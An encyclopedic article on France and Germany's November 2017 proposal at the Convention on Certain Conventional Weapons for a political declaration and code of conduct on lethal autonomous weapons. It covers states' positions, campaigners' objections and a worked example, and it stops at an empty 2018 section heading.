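# France and Germany's 2017 proposal for a political declaration on lethal autonomous weapons

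## What France and Germany proposed in November 2017

In November 2017 France and Germany proposed that states adopt a political declaration on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) and an accompanying, politically binding code of conduct. Neither text would have been legally binding. They made the proposal at a meeting in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause needless suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately.

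LAWS are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. States have never agreed on a more exact definition. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines them broadly, as any weapon with autonomy in its "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets (quoted in Evans, 2018, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems at the First and Second U.N. GGE Meetings*). By that definition some LAWS already exist, and the ICRC has cited defensive systems on ships and on land. France told the meeting that LAWS are only those weapons with no human supervision at all once activated, and that they belong to the future. A ship's gun that finds and fires at incoming missiles while a sailor watches, ready to switch it off, meets the ICRC's definition but not France's.

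### The convention and its consensus rule

The CCW is an umbrella treaty whose restrictions on particular weapons are in separate protocols. There are five so far, covering fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. States can add a protocol when a new weapon concerns them, as they did in 1995 to ban blinding lasers pre-emptively. Campaigners against LAWS often cite that ban as a model. A protocol binds only the states that join it. At the end of 2017 the convention had 125 parties, not all of which had ratified every protocol, according to Davis and Verbruggen in *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

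In practice the parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a protocol, even one it would not have to join. Davis and Verbruggen blame the deadlock in many CCW discussions partly on states that exploit this practice.

A political declaration is much less demanding for a government than a protocol because it is not legally binding and requires no ratification or parliamentary vote. A state that endorses one makes a public commitment, and other governments can complain if it breaks that commitment. A declaration by the CCW would still have needed consensus, so a single state could have blocked it, as with a treaty.

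### How the talks reached November 2017

CCW members held informal expert meetings on LAWS in 2014, 2015 and 2016. In December 2016, at the convention's Fifth Review Conference, they moved the subject to a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which the United Nations' *Final report* (2017) describes as "open-ended", meaning that any party may take part. The conference asked the group first to identify the characteristics of LAWS and draft a working definition, and to examine how existing law applies. The most important body of law was international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, which requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. The conference also listed other topics, including accountability, ethics, arms races and the risk of such weapons reaching armed groups.

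The group was supposed to meet for ten days in 2017, in two sessions, but met for only five. The first session, due to open on 24 April, was postponed to August, and then the CCW's president, the British ambassador Matthew Rowland, cancelled it because member states had not paid their dues. Brazil owed most of the money and had paid nothing since 2010, according to *Report on Activities* (2018) by Mary Wareham, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a treaty against LAWS. Davis and Verbruggen also attribute the cancellation to UN accounting rules, which required all the money for a meeting to arrive before the meeting could begin. Brazil paid what it owed later in the year, and the GGE met on 13–17 November with 86 countries present. Its chair, the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill, regretted that eighteen months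 had gone by without a formal discussion.

### The elements of the proposal

The Franco-German working paper, CCW/GGE.1/2017/WP.4, is titled "For consideration by the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)". It is one of ten working papers in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, also published daily accounts of the session. Germany gave its general statement on the Monday and France on the Wednesday, and both spoke again on Wednesday afternoon. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists neither country among the speakers in Thursday's debate on the way ahead, so only other delegations discussed the proposal that day.

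According to Acheson (2017), in *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?*, France and Germany said on the Wednesday afternoon that a prohibition was premature and that they preferred a political declaration, further "soft law" such as a politically binding code of conduct, and a body of technical experts within the CCW. They also supported national weapons reviews and more transparency about them.

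According to Evans's summary of the working paper, states would use the declaration to affirm their desire to maintain human control over lethal force. This is a general statement of shared intent, but the two governments' remarks during the week give some idea of what they meant. France said that humans must keep the ability to take the final decision on the use of lethal force, and Germany said that human control is necessary over decisions of life and death. Neither statement specifies how close to the strike the human decision has to come. A commander who approves one target a few seconds before impact has taken a final decision, but arguably a commander who launched the weapon an hour earlier with a description of what it may hit has also taken one.

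The declaration's contents were still open to negotiation. Switzerland thought the declaration could spell out the characteristics of autonomous weapons and commit states to a certain level of human control. Other supporters had different ideas about its contents and purpose, as Acheson reported the next day in *In pursuit of the unizonk* (2017).

**The code of conduct.** When diplomats call a code "politically binding", they mean that governments expect one another to comply and will hold it against a government that does not, although no court could enforce the text. A code normally covers more practical detail than a declaration, such as how armed forces test a weapon, train its operators and authorise its use. Accounts differ slightly on the order of the two texts. Belgium and Spain spoke of a declaration that could lead to a draft code, which makes the code a second step. Wareham describes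 a proposal for the CCW to produce both in 2018, which was a tight schedule for a body that had just lost half its meeting time because of unpaid bills.

**Openness about weapons reviews.** France and Germany wanted states to be more open about their weapons reviews, as did Japan, the Netherlands and Switzerland, and the Dutch suggested a guide to best practice. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already requires each party to check whether a new weapon would be lawful to use, and the European Union reminded states in a statement that this covers any future LAWS. But each state runs the check itself and decides how much to disclose. Greater openness would not have extended the duty to states outside the Protocol, and in 2021 France and Germany were still encouraging those states to join it or to accept the duty of review voluntarily.

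France and Germany proposed a group of technical experts. Latvia and Poland liked the idea and envisaged a group that would report to the GGE and help governments keep up with the technology. Cuba and Brazil feared that the group would not be open to every party, as the GGE is. France and Germany returned to the idea in their *Outline for a normative and operational framework on emerging technologies* (2021), in which the committee would monitor technological developments and states could use it to exchange information voluntarily on their weapons reviews.

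The 2021 outline attributes the committee to a Franco-German "non-paper" shared at the November 2017 session. A non-paper is an informal text that a government circulates without official standing, whereas WP.4 has a UN document number. The two are probably the same text, though, because their content matches, governments often circulate an idea informally before they submit it, and Reaching Critical Will lists only one Franco-German document for that session.

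### What the elements leave out

None of these elements prohibits anything. That was deliberate, given that both governments had told the meeting a prohibition was premature.

The proposals also lacked an agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. France, Belgium, Norway and the United Kingdom had each offered their own, and the British one described a machine that no army possessed, one able to understand "a high level of intent". Brazil, which wanted a treaty, said that it might accept a declaration if the exercise helped to produce a definition. It probably would not have said this if the proposals had already included one. A declaration can do without a definition more easily than a treaty can, because a general commitment to human control covers every weapon, whatever people call it. But without a definition, governments can endorse the same sentence with different weapons in mind.

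Third, the proposal did not include verification, meaning a way for outsiders to check that a state keeps its promises. More transparency about reviews would have shown governments more of one another's procedures, but only what each chose to disclose. The technical experts would have followed the technology rather than inspected arsenals. When verification of a ban came up that week, Wareham reports, two of the invited experts thought states could do it much as they verify the Chemical Weapons Convention, with help from industry.

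### A worked example

Suppose a state is developing a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles until it finds a target. This one patrols a stretch of road for up to an hour. Software compares its camera images with stored images of armoured vehicles, and when there is a match, the aircraft dives to attack without human approval.

Some obligations apply whatever happens in Geneva. The army may use the munition only in ways that respect IHL, which requires distinguishing a troop carrier from a school bus. If the state is a party to Additional Protocol I, its lawyers must review the weapon before the army fields it. That review would be difficult. Switzerland pointed out that autonomy in targeting raises questions for reviewers, and that linking a weapon to a network raises more, because the other systems on the network may never have been reviewed.

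If the state has endorsed the declaration, its defence ministry needs to explain where human control lies in this weapon. It can easily say that control lies with the officer who chose the road, the hour and the type of vehicle. The Netherlands argued along these lines at the meeting, speaking of human control "on the wider loop", the whole process of planning and deployment around the weapon. Brazil answered that the wider loop helps to establish who is responsible, but that compliance with IHL depends on control in the "inner loop", where the weapon picks out its target and strikes. A declaration that affirms human control in general terms is compatible with both views. In their 2021 outline, France and Germany counted setting a mission's objective, target types and limits in time and space as part of human control, alongside human judgement in the context of the attack.

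So the state would have to explain the munition but probably not change it. Other governments could ask in Geneva how the review went, and the state would be under some pressure to answer. If the code of conduct followed, they could also measure the state against agreed practices on matters such as testing or training. If the state ignored all of this and fielded the weapon, it would face criticism and perhaps some embarrassment, but no legal consequence unless it also broke IHL.

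A ban treaty would affect the project much earlier. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wanted a CCW protocol against the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons, so a state that had joined would be in breach while the munition was still a prototype. The effect on the design would depend largely on what the treaty prohibited. PAX's *Crunch Time* (2019) reports that in 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a legally binding instrument to guarantee meaningful human control. If that control had to cover the selection and attack of each target, the engineers would need to add a data link and an operator who confirms every vehicle before the dive, and to remove the mode in which the munition decides alone. Such a treaty would also give the lawyers reviewing the munition a rule to test it against, and the current design would fail. Article 36, a British organisation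 named after the provision, argued in *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) that national reviews cannot deal with growing autonomy unless states add a specific legal obligation of human control.

Treaty membership and the definition of LAWS both complicate the comparison. A state that stayed outside the treaty could lawfully keep building the munition, and within the CCW it could also use the consensus rule to block the treaty. If the negotiators had adopted France's understanding of LAWS as weapons with no human supervision once activated, engineers could have kept the munition legal under the ban by giving an operator a screen and an abort button.

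## The case for a declaration as a first step

France and Germany wanted states to commit to human control over lethal force before settling everything else about autonomous weapons. They made this case in November 2017 and again on 9 April 2018, in a joint statement on the opening day of the GGE's next session (Reaching Critical Will, *Statements from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*). According to a Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) press release for that session, the declaration's central commitment was that people should take the "ultimate decisions" about lethal force and keep "sufficient control".

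### Why a declaration and not a treaty

Both governments called a ban premature, but Germany also said that states could not delay action until they had resolved every complexity. Acheson reports that several supporters of a treaty made the same point. A declaration addressed both concerns, because governments can usually agree on a general commitment sooner than on a prohibition.

One obstacle to a ban was the lack of a definition of lethal autonomous weapons. The French foreign ministry still put this first among its reasons against a ban in January 2019, when it answered *Interdiction des systèmes d'armes létales autonomes (robots tueurs)*, a written question from Jean-Luc Lagleize, a member of parliament who wanted France to negotiate a ban without delay. *Preventive Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2019), by Dahlmann and Dickow of the German Institute for International and Security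 Affairs, explains the difficulty. If negotiators define autonomy broadly, a ban could cover weapons that armies already have, which most CCW members, including Germany, do not want. Negotiators could exempt everything built before a certain date, but a software update might later make an exempt weapon much more autonomous. Software that filters data and offers options to an operator makes autonomy even harder to define, since the operator may not understand how the software arrived at those options.

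A rule about human control avoids some of this trouble, but a treaty can include such a rule just as a declaration can, and the treaty that Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed would have done so. Egypt also pointed out in November 2017 that states had banned blinding lasers without defining them first. So the missing definition is a good reason to focus on human control, but a weaker reason to keep the commitment non-binding. It is still some reason to do so, because a government will want to know exactly what "control" requires before it accepts a legal duty to maintain it.

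The two governments' supporters also stressed that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, as the EU's *Group of Governmental Experts Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2018) said in April. On its own, this is only a reason to wait, and a supporter of a ban can reply that states will find it easiest to give up a weapon before their armies depend on it. It favours a declaration if governments are unsure whether some kinds of autonomy will prove useful. Rubner (2020), in *Diplomats vs. Robots*, argues that states do not want to limit their military capabilities too early. A non-binding text lets them set ground rules now, depart from them if circumstances change, and build on the text if a ban later proves necessary.

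Both governments held that international humanitarian law already applied to any lethal autonomous weapon, and France said it could not consider deploying one unless the weapon had proved able to comply. On that view, these weapons would be subject to law even without a treaty. But this premise gives little support to the case for a declaration. *One coin, two sides* (Pytlak, 2018) reports that the United States started from the same premise in April 2018 and opposed any new document, political or legal, because it considered existing law sufficient.

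A declaration has the advantage of being quicker to agree than a treaty. Switzerland called the declaration a pragmatic and achievable next step that could give the talks momentum. Nearly every delegation already accepted some form of human control, so the text would have started from near agreement, though this was partly because governments could read "sufficient control" in different ways. Dahlmann and Dickow thought that the consensus rule would most likely lead to a compromise, and that a declaration could serve as one by laying down the principle of human control and describing in more detail how states should implement it. They also thought that without agreement in the next year or two, states might move the subject to another forum, as they had with landmines and cluster munitions.

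A non-binding text can also gain legal weight over time if its content becomes part of customary law, which binds states without a treaty. Rubner notes that the ICRC drew on many soft-law sources for its study of customary IHL.

The French ministry's other reason was that the main states able to build such weapons would in all likelihood not ratify a ban. It asked what a preventive norm would be worth if only the states least likely to be concerned shared it. France wanted every state concerned to make a commitment within the CCW, which includes the United States, Russia, China and Israel. Seven years after the proposal, France (2024) still called the CCW the most appropriate forum, and Germany (2024) called it "uniquely suited".

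Rubner supports this reasoning with the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which states negotiated outside the CCW because they could not agree on a ban within it. That convention had 110 parties by 2020, but the main makers and users of the weapons had not joined. But Lagleize had reminded the government of France's role in banning anti-personnel mines, a ban that states also negotiated outside the CCW. The ministry did not address the comparison in its reply.

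The argument that a declaration would keep the military powers involved holds only if those powers would endorse one. In November 2017, according to Wareham, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States strongly opposed even discussing politically binding measures. France and Germany could still reasonably hope that further talks would persuade some of them to accept a non-binding text, whereas a treaty had almost no chance of winning their support.

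### France's reasons

France put LAWS on the CCW's agenda in 2013 and chaired the first meeting about them in 2014. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) thanked France for this in a letter to the armed forces minister, Florence Parly, on 3 April 2018, but said it was confused about French policy. According to the letter, French officials had said that the government "cannot ban something that does not exist" and had indicated that autonomous weapons might be more accurate than weapons under human control.

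The CCW's pre-emptive ban on blinding lasers is a counterexample to the first remark, although a laser built to blind people is much easier to describe than a degree of autonomy. The claim about accuracy, if true, is a reason never to ban such weapons rather than a reason to begin with a declaration.

It is also hard to reconcile with what President Emmanuel Macron had told *WIRED* magazine the week before the letter. Asked whether machines could ever be trusted to decide to kill without human intervention, Macron said he was "dead against that" because somebody has to be responsible. A machine could prepare everything and reduce the uncertainties, he said, but "the go or no-go decision should be a human decision". If a person must always decide, a weapon's accuracy without one is irrelevant. The two positions are more consistent if the officials were thinking of software that finds and identifies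 a target for a person to approve. France would then have had grounds to oppose a ban broad enough to cover that software, but not a narrow ban on weapons that attack without a human decision.

France was paying for such software at the time. On 16 March 2018 Parly had announced Man-Machine Teaming, a programme in which the manufacturers Dassault Aviation and Thales would develop AI for combat aircraft. Its aims included better "decision-making autonomy", though Parly promised to keep people in the decision loop.

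The French definition of LAWS left room for this work. Jeangène Vilmer (2021), who was a member of the defence ministry's ethics committee, describes in *A French Opinion on the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* how the committee later developed the definition. The committee rejected LAWS, which it defined as weapons able to change their own rules of operation and to act without any human assessment of the situation. But it found that "partially autonomous" weapons could be acceptable under certain conditions. Commanders may assign these weapons to identify and engage targets within limits of time and space.

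Loitering munitions such as the Israeli Harop are partially autonomous, according to Jeangène Vilmer, and the munition patrolling a road for an hour probably is too. Whether it would satisfy Macron depends on whether the "go" decision is the launch or the dive. Jeangène Vilmer calls the objection that France had renounced only a weapon nobody wanted a legitimate concern, but replies that the committee wanted to add rigour, not to legitimise any category of weapon. Even so, a declaration that used the French definition would have required France to give up very little.

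### Germany's reasons

Germany's government had promised its voters more than a declaration. In their coalition agreement of early 2018, the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats rejected autonomous weapons outside human control. English translations differ on what the parties wanted done about these weapons worldwide. The European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, writes in *Débat en Allemagne et en Europe sur les « robots tueurs »* that they called for states to proscribe the weapons, whereas Rubner writes that they wanted to "condemn" them. The difference matters because states can condemn a weapon in a declaration but need a treaty to outlaw it.

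According to ECFR, Germany chose a declaration because it had several conflicting interests, and the resulting position was "aimed at pleasing everyone". The public was uncomfortable with military matters, and many decision-makers still saw the country as a "civilian power" that prefers diplomacy to force. But the government was preparing a national AI strategy, and may have worried that a ban would limit research too early, since much of the technology has both civilian and military uses. It also wanted a joint position with France, especially after Donald Trump's election, and France would not support a ban.

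In September 2018, German Foreign Minister Heiko Maas asked states at the UN General Assembly to support "our initiative to ban fully autonomous weapons", according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *UN head calls for a ban* (2018). No such initiative was under discussion in Geneva. German officials then explained that the government was not pursuing a ban at that time, but was seeking a declaration on human control with France "as a first step".

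This explanation reconciles the declaration with the coalition agreement, provided that a second step follows. The German Federal Foreign Office later described a worldwide ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons as the government's aim in the CCW talks. France had made no similar promise. In April 2018, according to Wareham, it was one of five states that explicitly rejected any move to negotiate new international law, along with Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The French ministry's answer to Lagleize was milder and ruled out only the immediate opening of negotiations on a ban. But the two governments had not publicly agreed on what the first step should lead to.

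Germany's left-wing opposition did not accept the plan. The Greens and the Left Party wanted a binding ban, outside the CCW and without the military powers if necessary, and the Bundestag dismissed three of their bills in 2020. Rubner explains that such a treaty is meant to draw in hesitant states eventually, but doubts that it would work on the key military powers. Dahlmann and Dickow supported the government's call for a ban, but wanted the government to first define "human control", for example in a defence ministry strategy, because it was asking other states to affirm a principle it had not yet defined itself.

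### Who backed the proposal

Wareham lists the EU, Belgium, Spain and Switzerland as supporters at the November 2017 session. Other governments showed interest during that session or in 2018, but they did not all endorse the same thing.

| Government | What it endorsed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | The declaration, in both November 2017 and April 2018 | Wareham; Pytlak |
| Bulgaria, Luxembourg | The declaration, in April 2018 | Pytlak |
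| Spain | A declaration with a code of conduct alongside it; in April 2018 it said the proposal "warrants attention" | Pytlak |
| Switzerland | A declaration with a working definition, a shared understanding of autonomy in targeting, and commitments on human control, IHL and weapons reviews | Pytlak |
| Italy | Further consideration of the proposal, while staying open to others | Acheson; Pytlak |
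| Portugal | Interest in a declaration on human control, in autumn 2018 | Campaign to Stop Killer Robots |
| Japan | The working paper, which it called "persuasive and valuable" | Acheson |
| Argentina | A declaration and a list of best practices, as a "short-term option" | Pytlak |

The EU's support was less definite than Wareham's list suggests. In April 2018 the EU said that humans should make the decisions on lethal force, exert sufficient control over their weapons and remain accountable. This is very close to the Franco-German wording. But on next steps, the EU noted only that member states had tabled proposals, and did not name the declaration. It probably could not have gone further, because Austria wanted a ban and the United Kingdom, still a member, opposed regulation.

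Some of the proposal's other supporters wanted quite different outcomes. Japan praised the paper on the Wednesday of the November session, but Wareham's account of the Thursday lists it among the states opposed to any action at that stage. Belgium's parliament passed a resolution for a ban in June 2018, two months after the country's diplomats had backed the declaration.

The idea also had some independent support. *How to tame autonomous weapons*, an editorial that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, apparently from *The Economist*, called the Franco-German approach "realistic and sensible", while conceding that it would not halt autonomous weapons. It praised the code of conduct and greater openness about how states assess new weapons, but did not mention the declaration. Frank Sauer, an expert on LAWS who attended the talks with a campaign group, told ECFR that the declaration was "in fact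 a good first step", but warned that some countries might try to make it the last.

According to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons concludes its work for 2017* (2017), several supporters of a ban could support a declaration as an interim step if it was clearly oriented towards legally binding measures in the near term. Germany might have been able to agree to that condition, but France was not.

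## Objections from supporters of a treaty and from opponents of any new commitment

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and its members opposed the declaration from the start. On the day France and Germany defended their proposal at the November 2017 session, Human Rights Watch (2017), a Campaign co-founder, told delegates that a declaration, a code of conduct and better weapons reviews might have useful aspects but were "clearly inadequate". It argued that these measures would delay a ban and seemed to assume that states would keep pursuing autonomous weapons. It wanted at least four weeks of talks in 2018 and a new CCW protocol by the end of 2019.

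### The Campaign's objections

In an April 2018 letter to French defence minister Florence Parly, Mary Wareham, coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, wrote that the declaration and code of conduct lacked "moral and logical coherence" and seemed to reflect a wish to be seen doing "something". She asked France to drop these "half-measures", support negotiations on new international law, and adopt a national law against developing the weapons.

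Wareham did not explain the incoherence, but she had just quoted Macron's insistence that a human must make the decision to kill. She probably meant that a government that believes this should be willing to make it a legal duty. The French foreign ministry later argued that the main military powers would not ratify a ban. That is a reason to doubt that a ban would work, but it answers only part of the charge, because France could have passed a law for its own forces without waiting for other countries.

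The Nobel Women's Initiative, another campaign group, warned in November 2017 that a code of conduct could legitimise research towards fully autonomous weapons. For example, if a code covers testing and authorisation, an army that has followed every step can present its weapon as internationally approved, even though no state has agreed that the weapon is acceptable. Acheson reports that Switzerland answered a similar worry about a sentence in the session's report on how IHL applies to these weapons. Switzerland said that the sentence did not legitimise any weapon and only confirmed that the law constrains all of them. That defence works fairly well for a general declaration on human control, but less well for a detailed code, whose purpose is to describe acceptable practice.

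The Campaign particularly objected to Germany's position because the country's governing parties had rejected autonomous weapons in their coalition agreement. In March 2018, according to ECFR, it criticised Germany for going along with France's reluctance to back binding rules. Wareham's letter to Parly linked to a Politico article about criticism of both governments for not backing a ban. In May the Campaign listed Germany, Russia and the United States among about a dozen states opposed to negotiating new law. In August Wareham dismissed "meek political declarations" in a Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) press release. Germany replied that the declaration was only a first step, but this did not satisfy the campaigners. In 2019 they met in Berlin and again called on the government to demand a ban, The Wire reported.

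Treaty supporters' favourite precedent was the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, which states had agreed by consensus. Some governments feared that a ban would hold back civilian AI, and Algeria replied that the protocol had not harmed the civilian laser industry. But the precedent supports a narrower treaty than the Campaign wanted. *Keeping Control*, a PAX report on European governments' views, notes that the protocol prohibits the use and transfer of blinding lasers. The Campaign wanted its treaty to prohibit development and production as well. Algeria's comparison is also arguably too optimistic, since targeting software has much more in common with civilian software than a blinding laser has with a surveying instrument.

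### The states that wanted a treaty

The Campaign kept a list of states that had called for a ban. The list grew from 19 states before the November 2017 session to 22 afterwards, with the addition of Brazil, Iraq and Uganda. Austria, China, Colombia and Djibouti brought it to 26 in April 2018. Austria was the only EU member on the list, and China was the only major military power. But when the Campaign asked for details, Chinese diplomats said that they wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons but not their development or production, Wareham reports. Such a ban would let a state build and stockpile the weapons, ready to deploy if a war began.

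The treaty camp looked much larger with the support of the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of more than 100 mostly developing countries. Speaking for the movement in November 2017, Venezuela called for a binding instrument to ban or restrict LAWS, with a moratorium until states concluded one. The movement said that a political declaration or other voluntary measures could not substitute for such an instrument. A group of African states also called for a treaty in April 2018.

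The claim that most states wanted new law rests mainly on these statements, which are somewhat weaker evidence than they appear. In May 2018 the Campaign found only 32 states that had individually asked for new law, and it invited members of both groups to confirm their support in national statements. A government that does not object to a bloc's position may be unwilling to argue for it or to join the treaty later.

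Treaty supporters also disagreed about whether a declaration would help. Panama thought it would leave gaps. Algeria wanted the treaty first and voluntary mechanisms afterwards. Uganda argued that any attempt to avoid a prohibition would lead states to develop and test the weapons, and asked where those tests were most likely to happen. Cuba wanted the session's report to record that the Franco-German ideas lacked consensus.

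Argentina, Brazil and Chile were more open to the idea. Chile would accept a declaration that included a commitment to a moratorium. Argentina gave the most detailed account of how voluntary measures might lead to a treaty. States would first adopt a declaration as an explicit starting point for binding law, then compare how each of them reviews new weapons and list the minimum elements common to all the reviews. That list could become an acceptable basis for a treaty.

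### The proposal by Austria, Brazil and Chile

In August 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile asked the CCW to open negotiations on "a legally-binding instrument to ensure meaningful human control over critical functions" in LAWS. The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) describes both this proposal and the Franco-German declaration. Despite the dispute over them, both texts are about human control, and neither uses the word "ban".

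Apart from legal force, the main difference is that the three countries were more specific about when humans must have control. Their treaty covered the critical functions, so it would have applied to the moment when the patrolling munition picks out a vehicle and dives. The declaration did not tie control to any particular moment, so the officer who launched the munition could claim to have satisfied it. The same officer would find it harder to claim meaningful control over the selection of each target, though this would depend on what the negotiators meant by "meaningful". They would have had many terms to debate, since the chair of the GGE had collected six qualifiers for the human role, from "substantive" to "minimum indispensable extent of", and eight nouns for the role itself, including "control", "judgment" and "supervision".

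The wording is also awkward because its effect depends on how LAWS are defined. If they are weapons with no human supervision once activated, as France held, nobody can have meaningful control over their critical functions, so a treaty to ensure such control would ban them all. Under the ICRC's broader definition, the same wording would allow some LAWS and forbid others.

The three countries submitted a mandate (an instruction to the GGE for the following year), not a draft treaty. Germany proposed a rival mandate, under which the group would focus on "exploring and agreeing options for an Outcome Document". Germany's wording was easier for everyone to accept because that document could have been a declaration, a set of best practices or, in principle, a recommendation to negotiate a treaty.

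A political declaration and a treaty were compatible, at least in principle. Brazil and Chile were open to a declaration first, and the UN report records a view that the options before the group were not necessarily mutually exclusive. But a majority of states wanted to start negotiating a treaty in 2019, and the United States and Russia said they would reject any mandate to do so, according to *New law needed now* (Acheson, 30 August 2018). Under the consensus rule, their opposition was enough to block the mandate.

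### Frank Sauer's warning

Frank Sauer attended the talks with the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts that supports a prohibition. He thought the declaration was a good first step but feared that some countries would make it the last. In that case, the talks would not produce the ban that Germany's own coalition agreement had endorsed.

The declaration could stall work on a treaty even if Germany proposed it in good faith. A government that does not want a treaty could endorse the declaration, then say that the CCW has dealt with the subject and should see how the declaration works before doing more. Because every later step needs consensus, that government could hold the talks there indefinitely. Diplomats who want a treaty would meanwhile have lost their best argument, that states have done nothing.

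France may have wanted the process to end with the declaration. *Heed the European Parliament's Call*, published by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in September 2018, described the declaration as an interim measure for Germany but "the end goal" for France. This description comes from an opponent, but it fits France's refusal in April 2018 to consider negotiating new law.

If a declaration were an easy way to prevent a treaty, Russia and the United States, which had the strongest reasons to end the talks, should have welcomed it, but they did not. Perhaps they saw no need for it because they could already block a treaty without conceding anything. They may also have feared that a declaration would lead to further demands, as Germany hoped and the Campaign doubted.

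### The states that wanted no new commitment

Wareham lists Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as opposed even to politically binding measures in November 2017. The evidence is firmest for Russia and the United States. Acheson also reports that the United States did not support a declaration, and that Russia wanted no concrete result, even an interim one, and "particularly not a political declaration". Acheson's accounts of Wednesday and Thursday show that Israel and the United Kingdom opposed a ban, but not that they explicitly rejected the declaration.

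All four thought it was too early to act. The United Kingdom said it was too early for a ban because states had not yet defined the weapons, while Israel said it was too early to define them. Acheson calls this a catch-22 in a forum that needs consensus, since one state will not act without a definition and another will not discuss one. Russia called the existing definitions "theoretical, contemplative, and incomplete" and wanted to proceed in "little steps". The best reply was Germany's refusal to wait until states had resolved every complexity, but France and Germany had weakened it by agreeing with Russia that these weapons belonged to the future, which makes waiting seem less dangerous.

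Ray Acheson (2017), in *These are the droids we're looking for*, also questions the motives behind this caution. Acheson counts France among the states urging patience and argues that most of them were nuclear powers that already had research programmes on autonomous weapons. This suggests that delay would harm them less than it would harm everyone else, though it does not refute their arguments.

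The United Kingdom agreed with the United States that existing law was sufficient, and said that national weapons reviews were enough to determine whether a new weapon was lawful. France and Germany therefore needed to explain what a declaration would add to IHL. IHL does not expressly mention human control, but some delegations said in 2018 that states could derive the requirement from their duty to comply with the law. Opponents can call the declaration redundant if those delegations are right. If not, existing law has a gap, and supporters of a treaty can ask why a non-binding text should fill it. The declaration is most useful if governments are unsure whether IHL already requires human control, because it would commit them to the same reading of the law.

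Besides objecting to the proposal's timing and redundancy, the United States preferred to speak of "appropriate levels of human judgment" and denied that any fixed minimum of control should apply to every weapon. Russia disliked the premise even more, saying that machines were already better at targeting and that it was not sure it wanted to give the task back to humans. Neither government could easily have endorsed a text in which humans always make the final decision.

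Israel and the United States also argued that autonomy could reduce harm to civilians and danger to a state's own troops. Delegations presented real weapons to the GGE in 2018, including an anti-tank artillery shell that armies had used for fifteen years and two states had approved in legal reviews. The crew chooses only the target area. The shell releases two munitions, each of which scans a circle 200 metres across with heat and radar sensors, fires a metal slug if it detects a target, and otherwise destroys itself. Nobody can call off the munitions after their release. The delegation that presented the shell argued that its precision made it less destructive than an ordinary explosive round.

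Other participants were sceptical of such claims. Egypt and Sierra Leone had challenged an expert who predicted fewer civilian casualties, and Gautam Shroff, chief scientist at Tata Consultancy Services, told the GGE that very accurate deep-learning systems still make glaring errors with high confidence. The shell is a simple machine that looks for tanks, so its record provides little evidence about software that must distinguish fighters from civilians.

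Even if the benefits are real, they are a much stronger argument against a ban than against the declaration, which would not have prohibited anything. But a military power might still hesitate to support the declaration. An army that uses the shell, for example, would have to say that choosing the target area is the final human decision, and other governments could dispute that at every meeting.

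China also rejected the declaration, for nearly the opposite reason. It called for "fundamental solutions" instead of "interim placebos", although it also opposed any concrete action at that stage. France had wanted a text that the main military powers could accept, but according to these accounts the United States, Russia, China and Israel all opposed the declaration, so the compromise had no more chance of consensus than a treaty did.

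### Where the camps part

Much of the dispute was about whether a declaration would lead to a treaty or replace one. Argentina and Germany expected it to lead to further measures, while the Non-Aligned Movement and the Campaign feared that it would not. Including a date for negotiations could have settled this, but France would not have accepted one, and the UN report describes the declaration as "without prejudice to policy outcomes". Supporting the declaration did not permanently commit a government to opposing a treaty. By 2025, France and Germany were among 42 states that called draft rules ready for negotiation, according to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*.

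The camps also disagreed about whether a forum that works by consensus could produce anything stronger. Human Rights Watch thought it could if states gave it enough time, and said that the CCW had succeeded only when it devoted four weeks or more to a subject. By August 2018 the Campaign was less patient, and Wareham (2018), in *Address killer robot concerns by creating new law*, wrote that states should explore other forums if the CCW was not up to the task. Human Rights Watch (2019) pointed out that many governments had loudly rejected bans on landmines and cluster munitions but later joined treaties negotiated outside the CCW. France doubted the value of a treaty without the military powers, and China called such a treaty "meaningless". The consensus rule was also an obstacle to the declaration. A group of willing states could have issued one on their own, but without the powers whose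 commitment France wanted most.

Little evidence existed on whether a non-binding declaration would change what armed forces do. Wareham argued that only a ban treaty could effectively constrain autonomy in weapons. In November 2018 Human Rights Watch published a complaint that France was promising never to allow killer robots while developing programmes, such as Man-Machine Teaming, that reduced human control. France could answer that a pilot can still take the final decision when an aircraft's systems are more autonomous. A declaration would have let other governments press France on whether pilots really did so, but those governments would have had little evidence to use, since states publish few of their weapons reviews.

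Two states had already approved the anti-tank shell, and a declaration would almost certainly not have led them to withdraw it, because they could say that the gun crew was in control. A treaty that required control over each attack might have forced them to withdraw it, but only if they had joined the treaty.

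## What became of the proposal, 2018 to 2026

The CCW never adopted the declaration France and Germany proposed, and no code of conduct followed. The two governments launched a declaration on autonomous weapons outside the CCW in 2019, but it contained almost nothing about human control over lethal force. After that, they moved slowly towards the states that wanted new law, without quite joining them.

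### The option list and the ten principles of 2018

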